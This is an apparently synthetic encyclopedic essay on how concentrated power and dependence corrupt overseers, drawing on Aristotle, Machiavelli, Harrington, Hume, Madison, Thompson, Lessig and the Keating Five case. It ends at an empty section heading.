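# How concentrated power corrupts oversight: classical and modern accounts

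## What it means to corrupt an overseer

Most societies appoint overseers to check people and organisations that could otherwise do much as they please. Courts check governments, legislatures check ministers, regulators check banks and drug makers, auditors check company accounts, and boards check chief executives. Political thinkers have long asked whether those under oversight can corrupt their overseers. The worry is greatest where power is concentrated, meaning that the ability to get one's way belongs to so few people that others cannot easily refuse or replace them. A king, a landed class, a railway with the only line into a valley, or a company that employs half a town can all hold such power. Few writers on the subject deny that it sometimes endangers oversight, but they disagree about how often, by what means, and whether the damage repairs itself.

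### What an overseer does

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum's three tasks are therefore to observe, judge and compel.

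Little oversight remains if any one of these elements is missing. A ministry that puts all its files online is transparent, but Bovens does not count this as accountability, because no particular body has to read the files or ask about them. The power to compel matters even when nobody uses it, because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information. Many overseers depend on others for that power. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them, so they rely on a parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency.

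Influence can spoil each task without a bribe. An overseer observes badly when the party it oversees chooses the day of the visit, supplies the samples, or decides which incidents are worth reporting. It judges badly when it has the facts but interprets them too leniently, perhaps because its staff learned their standards from the industry. It compels badly when it punishes a breach with a fine smaller than the cost of obeying the rule, or when no superior will back its order. Each task depends on the one before it, so an early failure undermines the later ones. An inspector given false readings can judge them honestly and still reach the conclusion the factory wanted, so her honesty is not evidence that the oversight works.

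Oversight often fails without anyone corrupting it. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, cites the philosopher Seumas Miller's example of a court system whose funding shrinks over several decades, so that its service declines, perhaps without anyone noticing. Miller calls this corrosion and reserves "corruption" for cases where someone is at fault. The two can be hard to tell apart, though, because a powerful litigant may have lobbied for the cuts.

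### Three senses of corruption

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Corruption* argues that the popular definition, "the abuse of power by a public official for private gain", covers only some cases. It fits a planning officer who takes cash for a permit. It leaves out a boxer who throws a fight for money, because he holds no public office, and police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice, because they gain nothing. Corruption can also be legal, as when American companies could lawfully offer bribes to win foreign contracts until 1977. Still, an official's misuse of office for personal gain is an important class of corruption, usually called individual corruption. To establish it, Thompson notes, an accuser has to show that the official knew or should have known that the gain came in exchange for the favour.

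Influence that is often legal and open can also corrupt an institution by tending to subvert its legitimate procedures or purpose, even if nobody inside has a corrupt motive. Thompson, who developed this idea of institutional corruption in the 1990s, mentions auditing firms that rely exclusively on fees from a company they audit. Fees are a normal part of auditing, and the partners may be scrupulous. The fault is in the arrangement, and it is hard to see from within because everyone involved can reasonably believe they are doing their job. Some theorists reject the idea of corruption without corrupt people. Maria Paola Ferretti, whom Thompson cites, argues that institutional corruption always traces back to culpable individuals. A reformer who agrees with her will look for someone to hold responsible, whereas one who agrees with Thompson will look first for a rule or funding source to change.

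Greek and Roman writers saw corruption mainly as the decay of a whole political order. Wallis (2006), in *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, traces the idea from Aristotle, who separated governments that rule for the common interest from perverted forms that rule for a private one. People thought of a constitution almost literally as a body, which could decay. The Greek historian Polybius described this decay as a cycle in which kingship sinks into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy (rule by a wealthy few) and democracy into mob rule. Dobel (1978), in *The Corruption of a State*, draws on five thinkers from Thucydides to Rousseau and also locates corruption in the citizens, defining it as their moral incapacity to commit themselves, in a reasonably disinterested way, to the common welfare. Philp (1998), in *Corruption*, contrasts these classical accounts with narrower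 modern ones. The classical accounts associated corruption with the eventual destruction of the state and with the collapse of civic virtue, the disposition to put the common good before private or factional advantage.

Critics of the Crown in eighteenth-century Britain applied this broad sense of the word to an overseer, Parliament. They complained that the king's ministers were filling it with people who lived on government patronage. Parliament kept its legal power to refuse the king, but its members had acquired a reason not to use it. The critics called the constitution itself corrupt, by which they meant more than that some members had sold their votes. Wallis points out that they feared politicians who hand out economic privileges to gain political control, whereas a reader today thinks first of businesses that buy politicians.

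Anyone who calls an overseer corrupt, in any of these senses, relies on an idea of how that overseer should work, and people can dispute that idea. Thompson concedes this to critics who ask who decides on the norms, but he replies that people can agree on enough of them, such as a fair chance to take part in decisions, to proceed with reform.

### Power on paper and power in practice

Law or office assigns formal power, such as a vote, a veto or the right to refuse a licence. Economists call this *de jure* power. Informal, or *de facto*, power comes from money, organisation, knowledge or force. Parliament under royal patronage had considerable formal power, but this did little to help it oversee the Crown.

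In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) build a mathematical model in which informal power can offset a loss of formal power. Landowners in the model lose formal power when their country becomes a democracy, so they invest more in informal power, for example through lobbying, bribery, control of the political parties or paramilitary violence. Depending on the assumptions, they regain some or all of the power they lost. Informal power can also influence a formal decision by much gentler means, as an invented example can show.

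In a hypothetical town of 8,000 people, the only large employer is a foundry with 1,100 workers, and the council pays one factory inspector. The law allows her to shut any furnace whose dust exceeds a limit, and the foundry has no legal power to appoint, dismiss or overrule her.

A foundry's dust meters stand inside the plant, and the foundry's engineers calibrate them. The inspector has no laboratory and only one afternoon a week for the site. When a reading looks odd, the engineer who took it is the person best able to explain it, and his explanations are usually right. After some years, she understands the plant mostly in his terms.

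Favours can also corrupt an overseer. The company lends the council a snowplough, pays for the school's sports hall and gives the inspector lunch in the canteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a smaller gift. One free hamburger does not usually corrupt a police officer, but a series of them given to several officers might, if the hamburger joint ends up with round-the-clock police protection and its owner intended that. No single lunch changes a dust reading, but repeated lunches make it easier for the inspector to give the manager the benefit of the doubt.

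Jobs at the foundry affect her too. Her brother-in-law works in the casting shop. The foundry pays its safety manager twice what an inspector earns, and the last two safety managers were former inspectors. Nobody has offered her the job, but she would rather not get a reputation for being impossible to work with.

The company's threat to leave mainly affects what the inspector dares to make it do. The manager mentions to the mayor that head office is comparing sites. Most of the town's tax revenue comes from the foundry, and the mayor sets the inspector's budget. When the readings finally come in a third above the limit, she could shut the furnace, but she gives the company eighteen months to fit new filters. She signs the decision herself, it is lawful, and an investigator would find no bribe in her bank account.

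The delay may also have been the right decision. If a shutdown would really close the plant, then 1,100 households have a stake in the delay, and an inspector who ignored them would be a poor public servant. Influence alone is not corruption, and her order could have resulted from either. Thompson would ask whether the conditions behind the order tend to subvert the proper procedure. In this town they do, because she had every reason to grant the delay even if the talk of other sites was a bluff, and she had no way to find out whether it was.

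Real towns have come close to this. In *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, Greer describes Gary, Indiana, a city of 175,000 that U.S. Steel built as a company town and whose economy the company's steelworks still dominated. Although Richard Hatcher, whom Greer calls an insurgent, had been mayor since 1968, efforts at all levels of government to reduce the city's water pollution had reached an impasse. Greer describes the company's impact on local politics as pervasive. But cost and engineering can also stall a clean-up, so the impasse alone does not prove that the company's influence caused it.

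### Who guards the guards?

The obvious remedy is to have someone oversee the inspector, such as a state office that can review her decisions. The standard question about such remedies comes from the Roman poet Juvenal: who will guard the guards themselves? In his sixth satire, friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and post guards, and the poet answers that a clever wife will begin by winning over the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2018), in the text of his 2007 Nobel lecture, discusses the line alongside Plato's *Republic*, in which Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thinks a casual look at the newspapers is enough to refute Glaucon's view.

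The joke points to a real design problem. The state office needs power over the inspector to correct her rather than only watch her, but power over her orders is also power over the foundry. That gives people a reason to corrupt the office, and it gives the office's own staff a power that somebody ought to check. Any third body above the state office would raise the same problem.

Extra layers of oversight can still help, but how much depends on how they fit together. Suppose the foundry has a one-in-five chance of corrupting any one overseer. If it must corrupt both the inspector and the state office to escape an order, and the two chances are independent, it succeeds one time in 25. If both offices rely on the foundry's own meters, fooling one mostly fools the other, and the chance stays near one in five. If either office can cancel the order on its own, and the chances are again independent,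 adding the second overseer raises the foundry's chance of escape to 36 percent.

The chain of oversight has to end somewhere. It can end with a guardian whom people simply trust, as Glaucon hoped, or with overseers who check one another. It can also lead back to the citizens, who then have to be willing and able to check the overseers themselves.

### What the dispute is about

The foundry story rests on the assumption that concentrated power turns into influence over overseers, but it isn't evidence for that assumption. Thompson reports that studies have generally found no significant correlation between campaign contributions and legislators' recorded votes, although big contributors do get more access.

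If an overseer is being influenced, the right remedy depends on how. A ban on gifts would stop the inspector's free lunches but would not change where the meters are placed.

The process might correct itself if a scandal, a second employer or an angry electorate restored the inspector's courage. But the eighteen-month delay saved the foundry money, which it can spend on winning the next one.

There are six main positions. On the classical republican view, great inequality and private favours erode civic virtue until neither citizens nor officials care to check the powerful. On the dependence view, the fault lies in what an institution relies on, because even honest officials come to favour whoever supplies their money, information or careers. Constitutional writers answer that dividing a government's powers well can preserve oversight even among ambitious and self-interested people, because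 each office has reasons to resist the others. Theorists of regulatory capture expect regulation to drift towards the regulated industry's interests, since each decision matters a great deal to a few firms and very little to any one member of the public. The oligarchy view is that the wealthy use their wealth to rewrite the rules, including those meant to limit it. Sceptics reply that money buys far less influence than most people suppose, and that much apparent influence is agreement that existed before anyone paid.

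## The classical view: inequality and private favours corrupt citizens

Classical republican writers traced bad oversight to the citizens, both those who hold office and those who choose them. In their view, great differences in wealth let a few people buy the loyalty of many, and laws stop working once both sides are used to this exchange. Aristotle set out parts of this view in the fourth century BC. The Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli gave the fullest account of the process in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, his commentary from the 1510s on Livy's history of early Rome.

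### The Spartan ephors

In the *Politics*, Aristotle explains why rulers start to serve themselves instead of the common interest. Citizens used to take turns in office, he writes, and each trusted the next man to look after his affairs. By Aristotle's own time, office brought in money, so they wanted to hold it all the time, as if they were invalids who stayed healthy only while they ruled.

Aristotle's best example of corrupted oversight is Sparta, where five officials called ephors decided the most important cases and every other magistrate answered to them. Any citizen could become an ephor, so the post often went to very poor men, who were easy to bribe. Aristotle mentions many past cases and a recent affair involving the Andrians, in which bribed ephors did their best to ruin the city. The ephors were also so powerful that even the kings had to seek their favour.

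Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because members of Sparta's council of elders took bribes too. The elders came from the nobility and sat for life. Aristotle thinks they were corrupt because, in practice, they answered to nobody. He considers the reply that the ephors could call them to account, but he thinks the ephors already had too much power.

Aristotle also criticises Sparta for letting its land pass into a few hands. By his figures, the country could support 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 infantry, yet fewer than 1,000 citizens remained. Since these citizens owned most of the land, they did not look closely at what one another paid in tax.

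Aristotle's general remedy is to make office unprofitable. Officials should hand over public money in front of the whole assembly, several citizen bodies should keep copies of the accounts, and the law should honour magistrates with a reputation for honesty. The poor would then prefer to get on with their own work, and the rich, who don't need public money, would serve. This protects the treasury, but it would have done less to prevent corruption among the ephors, because a poor man in an unpaid post still needs money. If only rich men can afford the post, the rich end up overseeing themselves. As a precaution against the rich, Aristotle adds that laws should stop anyone gaining too much power through money or friends, and that the city should send abroad anyone the laws fail to stop.

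### Why good governments decay

Machiavelli retells the cycle of decay that Polybius described in the sixth book of his *Histories*, and he makes inheritance the cause of nearly every change. People choose their first princes for prudence and justice, but the princes' heirs get the post without earning it and compete only in luxury. Their subjects come to hate them, so the heirs grow afraid and resort to violence. Rich and spirited men then lead a revolt, and they govern well while they remember the tyranny. Their children have never known bad fortune, refuse to live as equals and become greedy. The crowd overthrows them and sets up a popular government, which lasts about as long as the generation that founded it. After that nobody fears the law, and people return to rule by a prince.

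On this account, power corrupts mainly those who did not have to win it. Psychologists have since tried to test this claim about character in other forms. Machiavelli's first answer is a mixed constitution, in which a prince or consuls, the nobles and the people share power and "one watches the other". But he did not think that design was enough. He argues that good customs need laws to support them, and that laws need good customs to be respected.

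### From a loan to a faction

A republic needs citizens with great reputations, but such citizens sometimes destroy it, so Machiavelli asks how they gained their reputations. A citizen can earn a reputation publicly, by giving good advice or acting for the common advantage, and a republic should reward him generously for this. He can also earn one privately, by lending people money, helping them marry off their daughters or defending them against the magistrates. The Victorian translation calls these practices "secret", but the Italian word is closer to "private", and some of them happen in full view. A company that openly pays for a school's sports hall is still using the private route.

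Private favours turn into power because recipients feel indebted to the giver. A free government struggles to win the same loyalty because it gives out honours by fixed rules and for merit, so a man who receives one thinks he deserved it and feels no debt. While its other benefits last, people don't notice them, such as being able to enjoy their property without fear, but a man who takes a patron's loan knows who helped him and when. Machiavelli remarks that a newly free state makes bitter enemies and no warm friends, whereas a patron gains friends quickly.

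The friends a patron wins through private favours become his partisans, and their support encourages him to break the law. One of the favours Machiavelli lists, defending people against the magistrates, itself interferes with oversight. Oversight weakens further when the patron's friends hold the offices responsible for judging him.

Rome's way of choosing consuls shows how this could happen without any change in the rules. The Romans gave the consulship only to men who asked for it. At first this worked well, because defeat was a disgrace and only men who thought themselves worthy would risk it. After Rome had conquered Africa, Asia and most of Greece, voters felt safe and began to prefer candidates who flattered them. Later they chose those with the most influence, and good men without backing were afraid to stand. Lawmaking declined in the same way. The tribunes, who protected the common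 people, and some other magistrates could propose a law, and any citizen could speak for or against it. In the end only powerful men proposed laws, and nobody dared to oppose them.

The Romans responded with new laws, including laws against luxury and canvassing for votes. Machiavelli thinks these failed because the Romans kept their old methods of choosing officials and passing laws. Under those methods, the people best at canvassing still won office and were then responsible for enforcing the law against it.

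Machiavelli's own history of Rome complicates the idea that corruption starts with private wealth. He blames the republic's fall on two things, the conflict over land and the extension of military commands. The extensions began sensibly, when the senate let Publilius Philo keep his army past the end of his term because he was about to win a siege. They became common as Rome's wars moved further away. Fewer men learned to command, and soldiers came to look to their general instead of the senate, which is how Marius, Sulla and Caesar found armies willing to follow them against the state. These private followings grew out of a public decision. Machiavelli also argues that unchecked authority will corrupt even a sound people very quickly, and that a poor man who holds it will soon acquire money and partisans. Inequality can therefore be a result of concentrated power as well as a cause.

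### What kind of inequality?

Machiavelli is harshest about "gentlemen", his term for people who live idly on the income from large estates. The worst of them also own castles and have subjects who obey them. He claims that Naples, the Romagna and Lombardy have never had a republic because they are full of such men, while Tuscany has three (Florence, Siena and Lucca) because it has almost none. He concludes that anyone who wants to found a republic among gentlemen must first get rid of them all.

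Machiavelli's favourable example is Germany, where he says the free cities allow no citizen to live as a gentleman. When such a city needs money, it sets a tax of one or two per cent of each person's wealth. Everyone swears to pay the right amount and drops it into a box, and nobody checks. He infers that they pay honestly, because the total matches what the city expects from earlier taxes of the same kind. The inference is weak, because the totals would also match if everyone had always cheated by the same fraction.

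Venice was a difficulty for Machiavelli because only "gentlemen" could hold office there, yet the republic had lasted for centuries. He replies that the Venetians are gentlemen in name only, since their money comes from trade and they have no castles or jurisdiction over other people. On this account, land and private force are the danger, and commercial wealth is fairly harmless. But that fits badly with his remarks about loans and dowries, which a merchant can supply at least as easily as a landowner. The Medici, who came to rule Florence, were bankers. Maher's dissertation on Machiavelli's view of inequality, *The Corrupt Republic* (2017), argues that the *Discourses* never make clear how inequality corrupts, and turns to his later *Florentine Histories* for the answer. On her reading, the *Histories* show Florence changing from a city dominated by nobles with private armies into a commercial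 one ruled through patronage, where inequality persisted but was harder to see.

### Was Spurius Maelius a threat?

Machiavelli uses the grain merchant Spurius Maelius as his test case. During a famine in Rome, Maelius, who was very wealthy, built up a private supply of grain and fed the people at his own expense. The commons adored him. The senate feared what his popularity might lead to and appointed a dictator, a magistrate with emergency powers and a limited term, who had Maelius killed.

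Machiavelli approves of Rome's punishment of Spurius Maelius, who gave out food during a famine. He writes that some actions look good and seem harmless but become dangerous to a republic unless somebody corrects them in time. Hungry people can't refuse food, and they remember who gave it to them. If Maelius had later wanted an office or protection from a court, a crowd would have been ready to help him.

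There is also a good case for Maelius. In Machiavelli's telling, he breaks no law, collects no weapons and asks for nothing in return, and without him people would have gone hungry. The commons also had reason to be wary of relying on the senate for food. Machiavelli recounts that in another famine the nobleman Coriolanus urged the senate to withhold imported corn to punish the commons and take away the power they had won. Maelius's grain made hungry people less dependent on the senate, which then decided that he was a danger to liberty.

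It is hard to say who should have judged Spurius Maelius, since the senators stood to lose from his popularity and the commons were receiving his corn. Machiavelli usually holds that powerful citizens should face definite charges, with evidence, before a large number of judges. He allows a dictator to step in when a false show of kindness has blinded the people and ordinary accusations no longer work. But that exception lets the senate set aside the people's judgement whenever it dislikes their favourite, and nothing in the story shows that Maelius's kindness was false.

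Machiavelli's advice elsewhere also counts against killing Maelius. He warns that attacking a rising citizen can speed his rise, as happened when Cosimo de' Medici's enemies banished him from Florence and his angry partisans brought him back as its ruler. He recommends instead being the first to use the methods by which such a citizen advances himself. In Rome, that would have meant buying corn with public money and handing it out in the city's name. The senate could have fed the people this way without deciding what Maelius intended.

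### Accusation, popular guardians and limits on wealth

Machiavelli puts most trust in a public right to accuse. It deters people from attacking the state's liberty and gives public anger a lawful outlet. When Coriolanus proposed starving the commons, they would have killed him as he left the senate house if the tribunes had not summoned him to answer a formal charge. Florence had no adequate procedure for this. Opponents of Francesco Valori, a leading citizen they thought too ambitious, could oppose him only by forming a rival faction, and the dispute ended in violence that hurt many people besides him. The court must also be large. Machiavelli says eight judges are not enough to try a powerful man, because such a small group will always do the will of a few.

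Machiavelli separates accusation from calumny, the spreading of charges in streets and markets where nobody has to prove them. He thinks a state should make accusation easy and punish calumny. He would also punish accusers whose charges turn out to be false, which could discourage a poor citizen with incomplete evidence from accusing a rich one.

Another of his Roman stories shows that the powerful can use accusations too. The people gave a plebeian dictator, Marcus Menenius, authority to investigate whether candidates had won the consulship and other honours by corrupt means. The nobles suspected he was targeting them. They spread the claim that plebeians, who lacked birth and merit, were the ones who needed to cheat, and they accused Menenius himself. He resigned and stood trial. The court acquitted him, but he had already given up the office that let him investigate.

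Machiavelli prefers the common people to the nobles as guardians of liberty. He argues that nobles want to dominate, while the commons mostly want not to be dominated and so have less to gain from abusing the position. He also thinks people who already have power cause more disorder than people who want it, because they never feel secure unless they are gaining more, and they have better means of getting it. He acknowledges that Sparta and Venice gave the guardianship to their nobles and stayed free for longer than Rome. He still follows Rome because he thinks a state that arms its people and expands can't keep them out of power. A small state that doesn't plan to expand therefore has little reason to follow him, though some of his present-day admirers want offices reserved for ordinary citizens anyway.

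Limits on private wealth are the hardest remedy to apply. Machiavelli thinks a well-ordered republic should keep the state rich and its citizens poor, and he admires Cincinnatus, who was ploughing his farm of about four acres when messengers told him he was dictator. But the Spartan ephors were also poor, and they sold their decisions. Machiavelli thinks the Romans were honest because high office was open to everyone with merit, which gave people less reason to chase money. He admits he can't identify the law that kept the Romans poor.

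Rome's agrarian law capped the land a citizen could own and divided conquered land among the people. Machiavelli says the nobles gave way fairly easily when the commons wanted a share of public offices but fought stubbornly over property. The struggle over the law lasted three hundred years and ended in civil war after the Gracchi, two reforming brothers, revived it. He praises their motives more than their methods, because he thinks a retroactive law against an old abuse only brings on the crisis sooner. But he also says the nobles would have enslaved Rome much earlier without such demands from the commons.

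Reform is safest while the danger is small, but at that stage hardly anyone can see the danger, and those who do can't persuade the others. Once everyone sees it, ordinary methods no longer work and somebody has to take power by force. Machiavelli doubts that a good man would be willing to do that, or that a bad man would use the power well afterwards.

### Guicciardini, Pocock and other critics

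Machiavelli's friend Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman who had governed provinces for the pope, wrote a commentary disagreeing with much of the *Discourses*. He thought that praising Rome's quarrels for the good laws they produced was like praising an illness for its medicine. He considered government a skill that most people lacked. He would let a large popular council choose officials, but he wanted an experienced senate to manage affairs. Maher points out that both men considered ordinary citizens reliable guards of freedom because they were far from power. She thinks Guicciardini missed what Machiavelli saw, that people with little power are also easy for a patron to win over.

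Aristotle had already considered the argument from expertise. If only a doctor can judge a doctor, then perhaps only experienced statesmen can judge statesmen. He replied that the person who lives in a house may judge it better than the builder, and that a crowd can judge better than any of its members, much as a dinner to which many people contribute can be better than one that one person pays for. He doubted that this was true of every crowd. His compromise, which he credited to the Athenian lawgiver Solon among others, lets the people elect officials and call them to account but not hold office individually. This answers much of Guicciardini's case, since running a treasury and noticing that money is missing take different skills. The compromise works less well when only insiders can tell whether anything has gone wrong.

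Another criticism is that civic virtue was a privilege. Aristotle excluded craftsmen and labourers from citizenship in the best state because he thought nobody living such a life could practise virtue, and he assumed that slaves would do much of the work. A "common good" defined by so few people might only be their own. This criticism seems right about Aristotle, because he makes virtue depend on leisure that other people's labour provides. Machiavelli argues nearly the opposite, that idle landowners corrupt the republic and the commons protect it. He still had in mind a body of male citizens, but his reasons for trusting people outside the ruling class do not depend on excluding anybody.

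The last objection is to the word "corruption" itself. J. G. A. Pocock's *The Machiavellian Moment* (1975) traces the language of virtue and corruption from Renaissance Florence to England and revolutionary America. Critics of this tradition complain that the word covers so many things, from luxury and patronage to simple selfishness, that it can explain any decline after the fact. Machiavelli, for example, asks why the Romans kept their freedom after expelling their kings but could not recover it after Caesar's death, and says the only possible explanation is that the people had become corrupt in between. If the main sign of corruption is that a people fails to stay free, corruption can't also explain the failure.

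Maher argues that Pocock and the historian Quentin Skinner treat corruption as a moral failing, the habit of putting selfish or factional interests above the common good. She thinks Machiavelli meant something more social, that people become corrupt when they get used to seeking security and advancement from wealthy patrons instead of through law and public institutions. An observer could look for this while a republic was still free by finding out where people go when they need a loan, a job or help with a magistrate. The choice of reading also affects the remedy, because moral education might help if the problem is selfishness but won't do much for a family that depends on a rich patron for food.

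Her version depends on a disputed interpretation of Machiavelli and is narrower than the classical idea. It explains well why the people Maelius fed might have protected him, but explains less well why the elders of Sparta took bribes even though they were of noble birth and held their seats for life.

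## The dependence view: officials bend towards those they rely on

Maher reads Machiavelli as saying that a patron can corrupt a hungry family without making anyone in it more selfish. Writers on dependence similarly think that an official can be corrupted without being greedy or dishonest. It is enough that her income, post or next election depends on someone other than the people she ought to serve.

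### Harrington on bread and land

The English republican James Harrington wrote in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that "he who wants [lacks] bread is his servant that will feed him". He reasoned that whoever feeds a whole people rules them, and since food comes from land, the form of government follows the ownership of land. If one man owns about three-quarters of a country, it is an absolute monarchy, as he believed Turkey was. If a nobility owns that much, it is a mixed monarchy. If no small group owns more land than everyone else combined, it is a commonwealth. Where nobles and people own about half each, he expected a struggle that ends only when one side has overcome the other.

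Thomas Hobbes argued that laws and agreements are only words unless someone with a sword enforces them. Harrington answered that an army "is a beast that has a great belly", so it ends up serving whoever owns the land that feeds it. A king may have the formal right to command soldiers, but if they are his nobles' tenants and eat his nobles' food, he can rule only on terms the nobles accept.

Harrington worried less about money than about land, because money can be lost quickly. He thought money might occasionally produce a man like Spurius Maelius, the Roman grain merchant, but that such men seldom or never succeed. He made an exception for places that live by trade and have little land, such as Holland and Genoa, where money can matter as much as land does elsewhere. Most rich countries are now more like Genoa than the England he knew, so his exception covers most of the cases that worry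 people today.

His remedy was a law limiting how much land anyone could own. Machiavelli had advised getting rid of the gentry, but he wanted to keep them. He wrote that a gentry ruins a popular government if it outweighs the people, but is otherwise its "very life and soul".

### Walpole's Parliament and Hume's defence

Harrington described whole countries and said little about how a particular official comes under someone's influence. His eighteenth-century successors had an example in Sir Robert Walpole, who led the British government from 1721 to 1742. Walpole could give members of the House of Commons paid posts under the Crown, and the same members voted on his taxes and could investigate his conduct. In the *Dissertation Upon Parties*, Walpole's rival Viscount Bolingbroke attacked a "grand corrupter" who boasted that he could seduce anyone he wished to win over.

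David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, accepted that the Crown influenced members through the posts it gave them and argued that the constitution needed this influence. Only the Commons could grant money, the king's veto had become little more than a formality, and the House of Lords could not resist the Commons without the Crown's support. The Commons could therefore have attached a condition to every grant and taken the Crown's powers one at a time. Hume asked why it had not, given how much people like power.

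Hume answered that the interest of the House conflicted with those of most of its members. The House would gain from weakening the Crown, but members who held or hoped for Crown offices would lose. These members, together with the honest and disinterested ones, could always stop the House from overturning the constitution. Hume wrote that people could call this influence corruption or dependence, but that a mixed government could not survive without some of it. He defended only influence through offices and honours. He compared private bribery to employing spies, which a good minister can scarcely justify, and thought that taking a bribe was always infamous.

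Hume complained that the opposition treated every degree of dependence as an attack on liberty instead of asking how much was safe. He admitted that nobody could specify the amount, because the Crown's power belongs to one person, and an able minister might control everything with the patronage that a dull one wastes.

In this defence, Hume accepts the mechanism that Walpole's critics described and disputes only whether it did harm. The defence also justifies less than Walpole needed, because a salary that discourages a member from stripping the king of his powers equally discourages him from looking into the minister's accounts. Hume offers no way to get the first effect without the second. His better point is that an overseer with no ties to anyone may come to need overseeing itself. Some twentieth-century political scientists argued more crudely that corruption can "grease the wheels"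 of a government too inefficient to work otherwise. Thompson reports that later research has discredited the broad version of that claim.

### "Dependent on the people alone"

The United States Constitution took the opposite approach to Walpole's and barred members of Congress from holding federal office. *The Federalist 52* (1788), which scholars generally credit to James Madison although Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, mentions this rule among the qualifications for the House of Representatives. Madison wanted the House to depend directly on the people, and he thought frequent elections were the only way to secure this. One of his warnings was the Irish parliament under George II, which by his account sat for about thirty-five years, with elections held only to fill vacancies.

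Madison also wrote that the House "ought to be dependent on the people alone", a phrase that later writers have often quoted. He was discussing who should have the vote, and argued that if state legislatures could decide that, the House would depend too much on the state governments. Later in the essay he considers whether other branches of the federal government might seduce the House from its duty, which is close to the complaint against Walpole, but he does not discuss campaign money or rich donors.

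The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig takes the phrase as the standard that Congress now fails. In *Institutional Corruptions* (2013) he argues that the framers understood independence as dependence on the right thing, as an independent judge depends on the law. Lessig calls it dependence corruption when an institution comes to rely on someone other than those it was meant to rely on. Sparling (2013), in *Political Corruption and the Concept of Dependence in Republican Thought*, repeats one of Lessig's images for this, a compass whose needle still works but no longer points north because its casing has become magnetic.

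Lessig explains the idea with an imaginary country, Lesterland, where roughly 145,000 people, or 0.05 percent of the population, are called Lester, about as many as in the United States. Only Lesters vote in the first round of each election. Everyone votes in the second, but only candidates who did extremely well among the Lesters can enter it. The people as a whole still have the final say, but every candidate has a reason to please the Lesters and a strong reason not to propose abolishing their round.

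He then argues that the United States already works this way, because candidates first have to do well with donors. In 2010, about 0.05 percent of Americans gave the maximum to any congressional candidate, and 0.26 percent gave more than $200. He thinks the real system is worse than the imaginary one, because Lesters come from every class and might feel a duty to the public, whereas donors come together around whatever issue they want to settle that year.

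Lessig has to distinguish this from ordinary politics, in which candidates court all sorts of groups. He compares a union that turns out its members for politicians who score 90 percent on its list of demands with a business association that gives money on the same terms. Both try to pull legislators away from judging each question on its merits, but Lessig condemns only the association, because the union offers votes, which every adult citizen has, while most people could never afford to become important donors. The comparison is persuasive about votes and money themselves but less so about organisations, since bringing a large membership to the polls takes staff and money.

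### Thompson's tests and the Keating Five

Lessig looks at the system as a whole, while Thompson begins with dealings between an official and an outsider. Thompson's favourite case is the Keating Five, the senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. In the 1980s Charles Keating used Lincoln Savings and Loan, a Californian mortgage lender, to finance risky property projects, and the Federal Home Loan Bank Board tried to restrain him. In April 1987, according to a guest commentary in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the five senators met the regulator's staff and urged them to ease up. Keating's contributions to the five, or to organisations they controlled, totalled $1.3 million.

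Lincoln stayed open for two years after regulators recommended seizing it, according to *No Wrist Slap for the Keating Five* in the Deseret News. The newspaper attributed this to Keating's political influence, although regulators can have other reasons to delay. By the time the Senate Ethics Committee finished its hearings, *The Keating Five* in The Christian Science Monitor put the expected cost of the collapse to taxpayers at $2 billion.

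A bribery charge would have been hard to prove. The legal journalist Stuart Taylor explained in *Thrift Thuggery* that a campaign contribution can be treated as a bribe only if a prosecutor can show a specific exchange. Donors and politicians rarely spell one out, and a senator can nearly always describe the favour as help for a constituent. Taylor noted that, by this reasoning, Keating was a constituent of five senators in four states.

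Thompson's three tests apply to cases like this. Corruption is more institutional and less individual when the official's gain mainly helps in doing the job, when the outsider receives access more than a particular decision, and when the gain and the access are linked under conditions that tend to subvert proper procedure.

The gain in the Keating case was largely political. Cranston solicited $994,000 in contributions while intervening with regulators, according to *Cranston Assails Helms for Ethics Report Release* in the Los Angeles Times. The Ethics Committee's resolution, extracted in the Los Angeles Times (1991), describes him as raising money for organisations in whose success he had "a deep concern". Politicians need such money, and voters expect them to look for it.

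The case fits the test of access less well. The senators gave Keating a hearing that few savers could have got, but they then acted for him by pressing the regulator. Thompson allows for such mixed cases, since he holds that corruption can be institutional to a greater or lesser degree.

To apply the last test, an investigator has to look beyond the five men and ask what tends to happen to bank supervision when senators can take money from a bank's owner and then summon its examiners. In his first article on the case, *Mediated Corruption* (1993), Thompson argued that such corruption requires neither a corrupt motive nor an improper benefit. The Ethics Committee had reached a partly similar view. It found that Cranston's fund-raising and official acts were "substantially linked" and condemned a pattern of conduct, although, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, he had broken no law or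 specific Senate rule.

The committee still judged the senators individually, finding that DeConcini and Riegle had given an appearance of impropriety and that Glenn and McCain had shown poor judgment. Its special counsel had found links between the dates of Keating's gifts and the actions of Cranston, DeConcini and Riegle, and had advised dropping Glenn and McCain from the inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Keating Aid and Acts by Senators Reported Linked*. Those links make it less likely that the three would have helped any constituent in the same way.

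Cranston defended himself by saying that his colleagues did the same. The Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Stunned as Regret Gives Way to Rebuttal*, described senators leafing through the committee's report or staring at the carpet as he spoke. "Everyone does it" is a poor answer to a charge of bribery, but if he was right, it strengthened the case against the Senate, because reprimanding one member would leave the practice unchanged.

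Thompson's account also explains why a ban is rarely enough. Unlike police, who don't need bribes, candidates need campaign funds, so a reformer has to find another source of funding. Medical research also needs money, but it need not come directly from the drug's maker. Thompson suggests that a doctor may own a diagnostic clinic as long as his profits don't depend on sending his own patients there.

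### Excluded citizens and culpable officials

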